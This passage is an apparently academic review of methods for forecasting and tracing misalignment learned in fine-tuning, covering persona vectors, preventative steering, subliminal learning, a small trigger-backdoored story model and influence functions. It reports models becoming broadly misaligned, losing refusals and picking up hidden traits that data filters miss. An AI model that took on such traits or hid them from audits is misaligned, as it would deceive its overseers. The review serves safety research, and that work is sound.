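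*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes emergent misalignment from a loss of refusals, in which a model complies with harmful requests that it used to decline. How often emergent misalignment appears depends on the questions. Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions but 6% on a set of 48, as Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. Flawed code contains nothing about enslaving humans, so reading the training data may not reveal the problem. A reliable forecast would let developers change the data before training on it.

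### Scoring a dataset along a trait

Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) proposed such a forecast in *Persona Vectors*. A persona vector is a direction in activation space that represents a character trait. To find the vector for evil, they gave a model pairs of opposing instructions, one asking for malice and the other for kindness, and had it answer the same questions under each. They discarded answers that a second language model judged not to follow the instructions. The vector is the average activation over the remaining malicious answers minus the average over the remaining kind ones.

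They then scored a dataset $D$ by its projection difference, which measures how much further the training responses lie along the vector than the model's own responses to the same prompts:

$$\Delta P = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i \in D} \big(a(x_i, y_i) - a(x_i, y_i')\big)\cdot \hat v.$$

Here $x_i$ is a prompt, $y_i$ the training response, $y_i'$ the model's own response, $a$ the activation averaged over the response, and $\hat v$ the persona vector scaled to length 1.

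Suppose activations have two dimensions and average $(4, 6)$ over the malicious answers and $(1, 2)$ over the kind ones. The difference is $(3, 4)$, which has length 5, so $\hat v = (0.6, 0.8)$. The table gives the scores of two training examples.

| Training example | Activation, training response | Projection | Activation, own response | Projection | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A villain's speech for a play | (5, 5) | 7.0 | (4, 5) | 6.4 | 0.6 |
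| A maths answer with a deliberate error | (2, 3) | 3.6 | (2, 0) | 1.2 | 2.4 |

The speech would look more dangerous than the maths answer if we measured only the projection of the training response. But the model would already write nearly the same speech, so training on it would change little. The maths answer differs much more from what the model would write.

*Where do LLM values come from* describes an experiment in which leaving out the model's own response gave the wrong forecast. A model trained to prefer the safer of two answers to provocative prompts became less safe, because even the preferred answers were less safe than its own. The paper also warns that a vector can have a generic component with which almost any dataset aligns, so a positive score means little until it is compared with scores for other datasets or traits.

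Generating the model's own responses takes most of the computation. *Concept Influence* (2026) treats projection difference as an approximation to an influence function and found that it takes almost ten times less computation than the full calculation.

### Testing the forecasts

Chen, Arditi and colleagues tested three traits (evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate) in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They wrote some datasets to display a trait openly. Others contained medical advice, code, mathematics or political arguments, each in a correct version and two versions with errors of different severity.

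They first checked that the vectors tracked the effects of fine-tuning. The shift in a model's activations along a trait's vector correlated with the measured change in that trait at 0.76 to 0.97. Shifts along the other traits' vectors also correlated with that change, at 0.34 to 0.86, so part of the signal is a general movement towards bad behaviour. Projection difference, calculated before any training, predicted which datasets would raise each trait most. It also largely separated individual examples in the flawed datasets from those in the correct ones. The score can therefore be used to identify suspicious examples, which is easier than estimating how much each one contributes to the trait.

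The researchers also tested projection difference on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real conversations with language models. Fine-tuning on the chats with the highest projection difference for a trait raised that trait more than fine-tuning on random chats. The researchers then used a language model to filter out chats that openly displayed the trait. In several cases, fine-tuning on the remaining high-scoring chats still raised it. Some of the chats that scored highly for sycophancy were romantic role-play, and in some that scored highly for hallucination, the model answered vague questions without asking what the user meant. Projection difference can therefore find examples that a language model filter would miss.

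Later attempts at prediction had mixed results. *Where do LLM values come from* tried to predict how fine-tuning would change the ranking of 265 values in a model's answers. Predictions from activations mostly correlated positively with the actual changes and needed only 1% of a dataset. But many values rise and fall with the model's general tendency to refuse, which may explain much of the success. A text-embedding model, which has no access to the target model's activations, predicted better on ordinary fine-tuning data. It failed on a dataset of buggy code, where predictions from activations had a moderate correlation with the actual changes.

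A correlation can also reflect the test questions more than the data. For each test question, Nadaf measured how the first step of fine-tuning on insecure code would change a model's preference for misaligned answers. This forecast correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with the changes after up to 375 steps. But it worked about as well for the harmless educational version of the code, so it mostly identified questions on which the model's answers were easy to change. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise predicted post-fine-tuning alignment scores using only the original model's activations on the evaluation prompts.

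### Reading the data with a language model

A language model can also assess many examples together. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) had one inspect a sample of each dataset and rate how coherently the data pushed towards a particular failure and how broadly it pushed towards misbehaviour. They used a simple statistical model to combine these ratings with how common the failure was in other fine-tuning runs and in the target model before fine-tuning.

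They tested it on five models and several datasets that they had held out. It ranked a case where the failure emerged above one where it did not about 80% of the time, where chance is 50%. Leading models that they simply asked for a forecast scored 48% to 65%. The comparison does not show whether activations would do better, because many of the target models were proprietary and their activations were unavailable.

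The ratings were less useful for cleaning real data. Chen, Lee and colleagues used them to filter 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a public fine-tuning dataset. On multiple-choice questions, the filtered data generally caused less misalignment than the full data, but it did not consistently do better than data with the same number of rows removed at random. In long open-ended conversations, the advantage over no filtering was within the margin of error.

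Filtering training data with a judge can fail to reduce misalignment even when the judge removes every visibly bad example. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) studied distillation in which a student model writes responses and learns to match a misaligned teacher's probabilities on them. A judge discarded 15–20% of the responses for misalignment or incoherence before training. This barely changed the students' misalignment rates, which were 39.3%, 36.8% and 34.4% in three model families without the filter and 39.6%, 37.6% and 33.8% with it.

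### Traits that nobody thought to name

Projection difference requires a vector for each trait, so researchers can't use it to predict a trait that nobody has listed. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) instead used SAE features, which researchers can find without naming them first. They took pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, from a public collection called Dolci. They grouped features that tend to activate together and compared how often each group appeared in the preferred and rejected answers. They predicted that training would increase the groups that appeared more often in the preferred answers.

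After training Llama-3.1-8B on the pairs, they measured the same feature groups in its new answers. The predictions explained 90% of the variance in the changes. Predictions for particular kinds of prompt explained 58%, partly because some kinds made up only about 0.1% of the data. Using the method, they found that Dolci rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, and the trained model did score lower on a safety test. However, they measured the changes on prompts from Dolci itself. Emergent misalignment is harder to predict because it appears on prompts unlike the training data.

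Fine-tuning on text that strongly activates a harmful feature also does not necessarily teach the trait. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found SAE features that caused misaligned answers when amplified. They searched a million web documents for those that most activated these features and found stories of villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same content did. A score based only on how strongly a document activates a feature therefore misses the effect of the text's form.

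### Steering during and after training

Persona vectors can also control a trait through steering, which adds a multiple of a vector to a model's activations as it runs. Developers can subtract the vector whenever the fine-tuned model generates text. They can instead add it only during fine-tuning, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues call preventative steering.

Steering a model toward an unwanted trait during training can keep the weights from learning it, because the steering supplies the shift they would otherwise learn. Suppose that fitting the training responses requires a shift of 2.4 along the evil vector. In ordinary fine-tuning, the weights learn to produce this shift. If steering supplies 2.4 during training, the weights have nothing to add, and the shift disappears when steering stops. If steering supplies 3, the weights learn a shift of $-0.6$. By the same reasoning, steering away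 from the trait during training should make the weights learn more of it. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) found that, in training on harmful medical advice, steering away from a misalignment direction increased misalignment, while steering with a random direction did not.

The arithmetic treats fine-tuning as adding a fixed vector to the activations. *Persona corruption and role miscasting* found some support for this: narrow fine-tuning moved a model's representations of different personas by nearly the same amount. The shift appeared whether or not the model became misaligned, so its direction is more useful for predicting misalignment than its presence.

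Bhalla and colleagues make a similar argument for training on preferences. Let $\pi_0$ be the starting model, $\pi^*$ the best model after training, and $c_i(x,y)$ a score for how clearly answer $y$ to prompt $x$ shows concept $i$. If the reward is a sum of the logarithms of these scores, then

$$\log \pi^*(y\mid x) = \log \pi_0(y\mid x) + \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i \log c_i(x,y) + K(x),$$

where $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away from $\pi_0$ and $K(x)$ does not depend on the answer. Steering towards an unwanted concept raises the starting probability of answers that show it, so training has less reason to do so.

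Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, compared the two kinds of steering while teaching Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 new facts. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the facts from about 6% to 93%, but also made the model hallucinate more. Steering after training brought hallucination back to its original level but cut accuracy to 37%. Steering during training had the same effect on hallucination but left accuracy at 79%. It also preserved accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, which steering after training reduced. On harmless medical data, steering during training pushed sycophancy and hallucination below their original levels, as the arithmetic predicts when steering supplies more than the data require.

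General-knowledge tests can miss some side effects of steering. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on data that encouraged hallucination and measured how often they complied with harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the strongest steering reduced this rate from 61% to 22%, while scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, hardly changed. Much of the drop may have come from restoring refusals that fine-tuning on the hallucination data seems to have weakened. With the sycophancy vector, the same model's compliance rate rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, while its results on a different safety benchmark improved.

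The traits themselves proved harder to suppress than in the earlier work. Hallucination stayed at 70% or above in all three models. Tang and colleagues steered one layer, whereas Chen and Arditi steered all of them, which may explain the difference. (Each result comes from a single run.)

A more drastic approach is to remove the direction from the activations throughout training. When Nadaf removed a small set of directions that separated reckless from cautious personas, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, but the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in the training data.

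### When the direction or the training method changes

A forecast uses a vector from the model before fine-tuning, so it could fail if training changes what the vector represents. The evidence so far suggests that persona vectors are fairly stable. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that they form early in pretraining and keep changing before they settle, and that early versions still steer the finished model. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%. Steering with an honesty vector from the original model lowered the rate to between 20.8% and 24.2%. The paper concludes that fine-tuning had not rotated the honesty direction. The partial recovery shows that the old vector still works, but it doesn't establish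 that the direction is unchanged.

A more serious difficulty is that the outcome can depend on the training method. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* trained Qwen2.5-32B on the same insecure code with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed, and with full fine-tuning. The LoRA model moved towards the misalignment direction and became broadly misaligned, while the fully fine-tuned model moved away from it and did not become broadly misaligned. Projection difference depends only on the data and the starting model, so it gives the same forecast for both runs and must be wrong about which way one of them moved.

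### Data with no visible sign of the trait

Subliminal learning is the hardest case for any method that inspects data. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a teacher model a trait, such as a love of owls, and had it produce unrelated data, such as lists of numbers. A student that started as a copy of the same model acquired the trait from the lists, even after the researchers filtered out any references to the trait.

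Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, tested whether the original model's activations reveal the trait before training. They averaged the activations over lists from a teacher steered towards an animal, then subtracted the average over lists the unmodified model had written for the same kind of prompt. This is close to a projection difference for the whole dataset. The resulting difference did not correlate with the animal's vector in either Gemma 2B or Llama 3.1 8B. Adding random noise to the weights of both teacher and student strengthened the transfer, which suggests that it relies on accidental connections in the network rather than on any meaning in the numbers.

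Gradients revealed more, which makes sense because they depend on how training would change the model. For steered teachers, the average gradient pointed partly along the animal's vector, clearly in Gemma and weakly in Llama. For teachers given the trait in their instructions, the gradients showed no sign of it either.

Training a single vector on the data, with the model's weights fixed, can also expose a hidden trait. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) recovered a vector close to the one that had steered the teacher, and could turn it into an accurate description of the bias. In Hadley and Gultepe's experiments, this method also worked for steered teachers but not for instructed ones. Because it requires some training, it lacks part of the advantage of forecasting what the data will teach before training on it.

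In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) report more success with activations. They averaged a model's activations on a dataset, added a multiple of that average to the model's activations without fine-tuning it, and asked it about its preferences. The datasets contained hidden biases that neither keyword searches nor GPT-4o detected. The table gives the percentage of Qwen3-14B's answers that named each target.

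| Hidden preference | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| The United Kingdom | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

The forecast was close for two preferences, far too low for Reagan, and in the wrong direction for New York. Wang, Xu and colleagues reported the best result over a range of multiples, so accuracy with a multiple chosen in advance could be lower. They also had to know which preference to ask about. Hadley and Gultepe had the same advantage, since they checked the gradients against known animal vectors. They concede that they would probably not have identified the hidden trait without those vectors.

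## Can a trait learned in fine-tuning be traced to data through a concept direction?

When a fine-tuned model shows an unwanted trait, a developer needs to find the training examples that caused it. Calculating which examples most influenced a single bad answer often turns up texts that share the answer's wording rather than the trait.

### Why one answer is a poor query

An answer's loss adds up the losses on its tokens, so its gradient describes how to make those exact tokens more likely. The effect is easiest to see in the output layer. There, the gradient at one token is the product of the activations $h$ entering the layer and the prediction error $e$, which is the model's probability for each vocabulary token, minus 1 for the token that came next. For a query token $q$ and a training token $z$, the dot product of the two gradients is

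$$(e_q \cdot e_z)\,(h_q \cdot h_z).$$

If the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.2 and spreads the rest thinly over a large vocabulary, the first factor is about 0.64 when the two next tokens are the same and close to 0 when they differ. A training text that expresses the same malice in other words therefore gets almost no credit from this layer. Lower layers can match more abstract properties, but their error signals also come from the output layer.

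In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues describe a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B that was asked about revenge. It recommended a black-market weapon, but also mentioned identity verification, privacy and freedom of speech. Ordinary influence functions gave the most weight to groups of training texts about legal terms, tax relief and food.

One remedy is to subtract the influence on a second, contrasting text. Sindlinger and colleagues ranked training sentences by their influence on a correct sentence minus their influence on an incorrect one with nearly the same words, which largely cancelled the effect of the shared wording. The subtraction was essential for reflexives and for words such as "anymore" that need a negation, but made little difference for facts. It also requires a matched pair of texts, which is hard to write for a trait like sycophancy that can take many forms.

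### Replacing the answer with a direction

Kowal and colleagues instead change the measured quantity. They take a concept direction $v$, such as the persona vector for evil, and measure how far the activations $a_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ lie along it: $f_v(x) = v \cdot a_\ell(x)$. The influence of training example $z$ is then

$$\mathcal{I}_v(z) = -\,\nabla f_v(x)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z),$$

and a positive value means that the example pushes the activations on text $x$ towards the trait. (The paper omits the minus sign.) For $x$, they used the fine-tuned model's own answers, choosing the ones that a language model rated highest for the trait. The full calculation is therefore possible only after fine-tuning.

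Weights above layer $\ell$ can't affect $f_v$, so the method misses any effect a training example has on how later layers turn the trait into words. The directions came from layer 20 of 28 in Qwen and layer 16 of 32 in Llama.

Cheaper scores follow from this formula by approximation. Write $J_x$ and $J_z$ for the matrices that relate small changes in the weights to changes in the activations on $x$ and $z$, and $g$ for the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activations. By the chain rule,

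$$\mathcal{I}_v(z) = -\,v^\top J_x\, H^{-1} J_z^\top g.$$

1. Replacing $H$ with the identity matrix gives $-v^\top (J_x J_z^\top)\, g$. This drops the correction for curvature, so the score no longer reflects how tightly other examples constrain each direction in weight space.
2. Replacing $J_x J_z^\top$ with the identity gives $-v \cdot g$. This drops the query text, and with it the effect that training on one text has on the activations for another.
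3. Replacing $-g$ with the activations on the training response minus those on the model's own response gives the projection difference.
4. Dropping the model's own response leaves $v \cdot a$, a plain dot product between the direction and the activations on the training response.

The second step may lose the most in emergent misalignment, where training on one subject changes answers about another. Suppose that $v = (1, 0)$, $-g = (0.1, 1)$, and $J_x J_z^\top$ has 1 on the diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere. The score is 0.6 before this step and 0.1 after it. The lost 0.5 came from a push along the second coordinate, which also moved the activation along $v$ because the two directions share weights.

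The paper assumes the third step rather than deriving it. It argues that a large loss gradient corresponds to a large gap between the two responses' activations, but it doesn't prove that the gradient and the gap point in the same direction. The fourth step can reverse a ranking, as it would for the villain's speech and the flawed maths answer in the earlier example.

Kowal and colleagues timed each method on 1,000 examples:

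| Method | What it drops from Concept Influence | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | Nothing, but its target is an answer | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | – | 1,170 |
| Projection difference | Curvature and the query text | 142 |
| Dot product | Also the model's own response | 57 |

The first two figures exclude the time needed to estimate the inverse Hessian, so the real gap is wider.

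### Removing and keeping the top-ranked examples

The researchers tested all four methods on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using datasets of opinions, medical advice, code and school mathematics. Half of each dataset was sound and half flawed. They fine-tuned the models on the whole mixture, ranked the examples, and then fine-tuned again, either without the top-ranked examples or on those alone. A language model scored the models' answers for evil or sycophancy from 0 to 100.

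Removing the top-ranked examples generally lowered the trait, and training on only those examples raised it. For evil in Qwen, Concept Influence did best on all four datasets. On the code data, training on the full mixture gave an evil score of about 1, while training on a small top-ranked subset gave about 10. Part of this increase may come from leaving out the sound half of the data. Training on a random subset of the flawed half would show whether the ranking does more than separate flawed code from sound code.

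The dot product was competitive on opinions and medical advice, but on the mathematics data it sometimes completely failed to find the harmful examples. In one of the problems, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. The flawed answer doubles 48 instead of halving it, giving a total of 144 instead of 72. The text isn't malicious, so there is little reason for it to lie far along the evil direction. Projection difference could still work on this dataset, but less reliably than the gradient-based methods.

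A text can also have high activation without teaching the trait. The web documents that Vetter and colleagues selected by activation did not reliably cause misalignment, even though fine-tuning on a feature's top 1,000 documents raised that feature's activation in 21 of 23 cases. Training can evidently move a model along a direction without producing the behaviour that the direction represents.

The order of the methods also depended on the trait and the model. For sycophancy in Qwen, projection difference was best on opinions and medical advice. Kowal and colleagues suggest that this is because Qwen was already somewhat sycophantic, which makes the comparison with its own responses more useful. In Llama, ordinary influence functions did worse than the methods that use a direction. (The code data caused no misalignment in Llama, so there was nothing to trace.)

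The three methods that use the direction mostly agreed with each other more than with influence functions, so the choice of target seems to matter a great deal. But the comparison favours these methods, because a persona vector draws on many contrasting answers, while the influence function used at most five bad answers. A fairer test would give the influence function a similar set of contrasting answers.

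A language model both filters the answers used to build the vector and scores the trait after retraining. If it rates dramatic language as evil, the vector may partly represent drama, and removing dramatic training examples would lower the score without making the model much safer. Human ratings or a test of harmful actions would help rule this out.

### Results on ordinary post-training data

To test a more realistic dataset than one that is half flawed, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B-Base on the English part of OASST1, a collection of human-written assistant conversations of which about 2–3% are toxic. They ranked the conversations by their estimated contribution to the evil trait and trained on those with the lowest estimates. They measured the model's ability with MTBench, a test of multi-turn conversation.

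| Training data | Ability score | Evil score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38 | 0.5 |
| All conversations | 67 | 2.3 |
| Safest 5% by dot product | 67 | 0.8 |

The method that needed the least compute gave the best result, matching the full dataset's ability score with a twentieth of the data. However, this was the best of many combinations of method and data size, and the evil scores were all near the bottom of a 100-point scale. Using less data may also explain some of the improvement, since the evil score rose with the amount of training data under every selection method.

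Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) applied a related method to a problem that nobody had planted. After OLMo 2 7B was trained on pairs of accepted and rejected answers, it complied with harmful requests that it had previously refused, if they came with a formatting instruction such as a word limit. The researchers averaged the difference in activations between the model's responses after and before this training to get a direction. They then scored each of 378,000 training pairs by how closely the difference between its accepted and rejected answers matched that direction. This is close to projection difference, with the rejected answer in place of the model's own response.

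Removing the top 30,000 pairs and retraining cut harmful responses by 63%, more than removing pairs ranked by a gradient-based method or a language-model judge. Swapping the accepted and rejected answers in those pairs instead cut harmful responses by 78%, but slightly reduced mathematics performance. The other two rankings did better in the test that removed the fewest pairs. Scoring took about 12 GPU-hours, compared with 128 for the gradient-based method.

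Other behaviours are harder to trace this way. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 25,000 examples and looked for the ones responsible for seven behaviours, such as using bold type or telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked the examples with influence functions, activation directions and a language-model judge. Except for refusal, removing the top-ranked 10% or 25% mostly worked no better than removing random examples. Even deleting every bold marker from the training data didn't reduce the share of answers with bold type.

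Fine-tuning on coding problems alone also produced most of the behaviours. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had acquired them before fine-tuning and that almost any assistant data brings them out. If so, no small set of fine-tuning examples is responsible, and a better ranking of the examples wouldn't find one.

They also ran a test with a known cause, mixing 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. They used each method to remove half of the mixture.

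| Method of removal | Risky examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| Influence functions (EK-FAC) | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Activation shift | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 0% |

The probe score is essentially a dot product with a direction learned by a classifier. The activation-shift score compares how fine-tuning moved the activations on each training example with how it moved them on questions that elicit the behaviour. Filtering with this score removed fewer risky examples than EK-FAC but halved the rate of misalignment, so it matters which bad examples are removed. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) also found that harmful examples differ in how much misalignment they cause, and that the worst ones depend on the model. But the judge beat every other method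 just by reading the text. Concept directions are therefore most useful when a judge can't detect what is wrong with the data, or when having it read everything would be too expensive.

### Grouping influential examples by feature

A list of influential examples doesn't show what they have in common. Kowal and colleagues ran the training examples through an SAE and, for each feature, added up the influence of the examples in which it was active. For the answer about revenge, Concept Influence gave the most weight to features for historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime. The corresponding examples came mostly from the flawed half of the data.

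The paper notes that the top feature's score was nearly 2,000 times the top score from ordinary influence functions, but this comparison means little because one score measures a change in activation and the other a change in loss. The SAE also came from a Gemma model, while the fine-tuned model was Qwen, so the features describe the subjects of the texts, as a topic classifier would, rather than the parts of Qwen that changed.

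The groups were still useful for filtering. When the researchers removed every example in the most influential groups and retrained, Concept Influence again reduced evil more than influence functions did. The advantage was largest when they removed between 25% and 80% of the data. Filtering at that scale means choosing between large parts of the dataset, since the top fifth of the method's features covered about 70% of the examples.

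All of this assumes that someone has named the trait, but a small experiment by Kowal and colleagues suggests a way to avoid this. They trained a 33-million-parameter story model to produce hostile text whenever a trigger appeared, then used crosscoders to find features whose directions had changed unusually during this training, without any information about the trigger. Using these features as the target, Concept Influence ranked the trigger examples well above the harmless ones, with an average precision of 0.946 where chance is about 0.5. However, the trigger examples made up half of the data, and finding a few among millions of ordinary texts would be much harder.

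### Tracing refusal through 75 features

A single direction can show that an example makes a model refuse more, but not which kinds of request it affects. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, replaced the direction with a linear model of refusal in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. From the 12,288 features of an SAE at layer 10, they kept the 75 whose average activation differed most clearly between harmful and harmless prompts. For thousands of test prompts, they recorded these activations, $X$, and the log-probability $Y$ that the model would begin its answer with "I can't". They then fitted one weight per feature with ridge regression, a linear fit that penalizes large weights:

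$$W = U^{-1} X^\top Y, \qquad U = X^\top X + \lambda I.$$

To attribute a change to a training example, they took one training step on it and measured the changes in the activations, $\Delta X$, and in the refusal scores, $\Delta Y$. To first order, the feature weights change by

$$\Delta W \approx \underbrace{U^{-1} X^\top \Delta Y}_{\text{through refusal}} + \underbrace{U^{-1}\big[\Delta X^\top (Y - XW) - X^\top \Delta X\, W\big]}_{\text{through activations}}.$$

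Here $Y - XW$ is the linear model's prediction error. For example, suppose a single feature has activations of 1 and 2 on two prompts, the refusal scores are 2 and 4, and there is no penalty. The feature's weight is then 2, and the error is zero. If a training step raises both refusal scores by 0.1, the weight rises by 0.06. If it instead raises both activations by 0.1, the weight falls by 0.12, even though the model is just as likely to refuse. Separating the two routes shows that a weight can change without a change in behaviour.

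For a feature that responds to requests about religious and ethnic groups, examples of refusing harmful requests and examples of answering harmless ones changed the activations about equally. The refusal examples had a larger effect on the weight because they raised the refusal scores more. Individual examples also affected unrelated features. Training the model to refuse a story about murdering a warthog moved the feature for violent scenes towards refusal, as expected, but it also moved the feature for religious and ethnic groups towards refusal and one for copyright permissions towards compliance.

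These explanations depend on the linear model, which fits poorly. On harmful prompts, its predictions of whether Llama would refuse were right 67.3% of the time, while always guessing the more common outcome would be right 62.6% of the time. On a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, it was right 69.6% of the time, against 68.0% for the same baseline. Its margin was larger on a balanced set of harmful prompts, at 63.9% against 50%. The 75 weights evidently leave out most of what determines refusal.

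Habibi and colleagues also tested whether the method could improve a training set of 100 refusals and 100 harmless answers. An automatic rule removed 86 examples whose influence seemed to be in the wrong direction. Separately, human reviewers examined 48 refusals that the method had flagged. They removed 34 for which none of the ten most affected features was both relevant to the request and moved in the right direction.

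| Training data | Accuracy from refusal probabilities (5,000 prompts) | Accuracy by language-model judge (200 prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 81.2% | 85.0% |
| All 200 examples | 84.3% | 79.5% |
| After automatic removal | 84.2% | 80.0% |
| After human review | 86.7% | 84.0% |

The largest gain over training on all the examples was 4.5 percentage points, or nine of the 200 judged answers, and it comes from a single training run. Even with that gain, the model was slightly less accurate by this measure than before fine-tuning. The automatic rule produced almost no improvement. One reason may be that the rule treats a high score as a push towards refusal, whereas the score measures whether an example strengthens the existing weights, and most of the largest weights predict compliance.

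Human review removed only refusals, leaving 66 refusals and 100 harmless answers in the data. Training on fewer refusals would by itself make the model less likely to refuse harmless requests, which is where most of the gain occurred. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that they need a matched random control. Removing 34 refusals at random, with several seeds, would show whether the linear model contributed to the improvement.

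## Are joint data-and-mechanism explanations more reliable than either alone?

An explanation that connects training data to a mechanism makes more claims than one about either alone, so it can be wrong in more ways. Researchers can test its reliability by checking whether it predicts the results of retraining on changed data, whether other random seeds and methods lead to the same explanation, and whether it rules out alternatives that the data or the mechanism alone would leave open. An explanation can pass one test and fail another. For example, a ranking of training examples by shared wording might be the same for every seed but fail to predict the results of retraining.

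### Do influence functions predict retraining?

In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) first tested influence functions on a network small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. It had five hidden units and classified iris flowers. They removed training examples one at a time, continued training from the finished weights, and compared the results with the influence estimates. The rank correlation was 0.97 with weight decay during training and 0.51 without it. Widening a similar network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56.

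On handwritten digits, the correlation for the test image with the highest loss was 0.87 in a network with 2,600 parameters and 0.22 in the much larger ResNet-50. Even in the small network, the estimates were accurate only for the training images with the highest scores. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, the correlations were below 0.15, but the retraining results were also unreliable. Training for two more epochs with every photograph included changed the loss on one test image by 0.679, which could easily hide the effect of removing a single photograph. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) re-examined the metrics and procedures behind such tests because the cause of the fragility was still unclear.

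*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) divides the mismatch between influence functions and retraining into five parts. Two are calculation errors, which come from treating the response to removing data as linear and from approximating the inverse Hessian. The other three arise because influence functions and retraining measure different things. Retraining from scratch can reach a different solution, damping holds the weights near their current values, and retraining a network that stopped early includes the effect of training for longer. These three differences accounted for most of the mismatch in every neural network tested.

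Stopping training early can change the measured effect of removing a data point. Suppose a model is fitting the mean of 1, 2 and 6, and training stops when the fitted mean reaches 2. Training to the end without the 6 gives 1.5, which is 0.5 lower. But training to the end on all three points would have given 3, so removing the 6 lowers the fully trained mean by 1.5.

Bae and colleagues then defined a quantity that leaves these differences out, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It starts from the trained weights $\theta^s$ and removes example $z$ while keeping the network close to its current state:

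$$\arg\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_i D_i(\theta,\theta^s) - \frac{1}{N}L(z,\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2.$$

Here $D_i$ measures how far the output on training example $i$ has moved, and $\lambda$ is the damping. For networks trained on handwritten digits, 20 random examples were removed one at a time, and the rank correlation was calculated between the influence estimates and the actual changes in test loss.

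| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Influence scores agree with the PBRF partly by construction, because its definition leaves only the two calculation errors. Bae and colleagues argue that the PBRF is enough for finding mislabelled or influential examples. Dai and colleagues likewise interpret their influence scores as responses to extra weight on training data, not as direct predictions of what retraining would produce. However, the claim that certain texts caused a circuit to form is about what would have formed without them, and a score can be wrong about that even if it estimates the PBRF accurately.

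Influence scores can also change from run to run. *f-INE* (2025) found large differences when only the order of the data changed. One example scored high when the model trained on it early and much lower when it came later. Some of this variation may be real, since an example's effect can depend on the stage of training. The amount of variation also depends on what researchers measure. Chen, Luo and Pan's rankings for attention heads agreed closely across seeds.

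### The case against influence functions in large models

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Mistral models with LoRA on mixtures of harmful and harmless examples, then tried to find the harmful examples behind a harmful answer. When about 8% of the data was harmful, the top example from three gradient-based methods was harmful between 0.1% and 21.2% of the time. Choosing the training example with the most similar activations found a harmful one at least 96% of the time. The gradient-based methods did much better when half the data was harmful (82.5% to 95%), and nearly matched activation similarity on arithmetic problems.

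These tests assume that the most influential examples belong to the same category as the query, which favours methods that search for similar examples. But Li and colleagues also fine-tuned models on the examples each method selected. The examples chosen by activation similarity gave better results on two of three tasks, so the choice of test doesn't fully explain the poor performance of influence functions.

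Their explanations for the failure are less convincing. Fine-tuning on harmful data and on harmless data changed Llama's weights by about the same amount, yet only the harmful data made the model comply with harmful requests. They conclude that changes in the weights may not correspond to changes in behaviour. But an influence function also uses the direction of the change, and two changes of equal size can have opposite effects.

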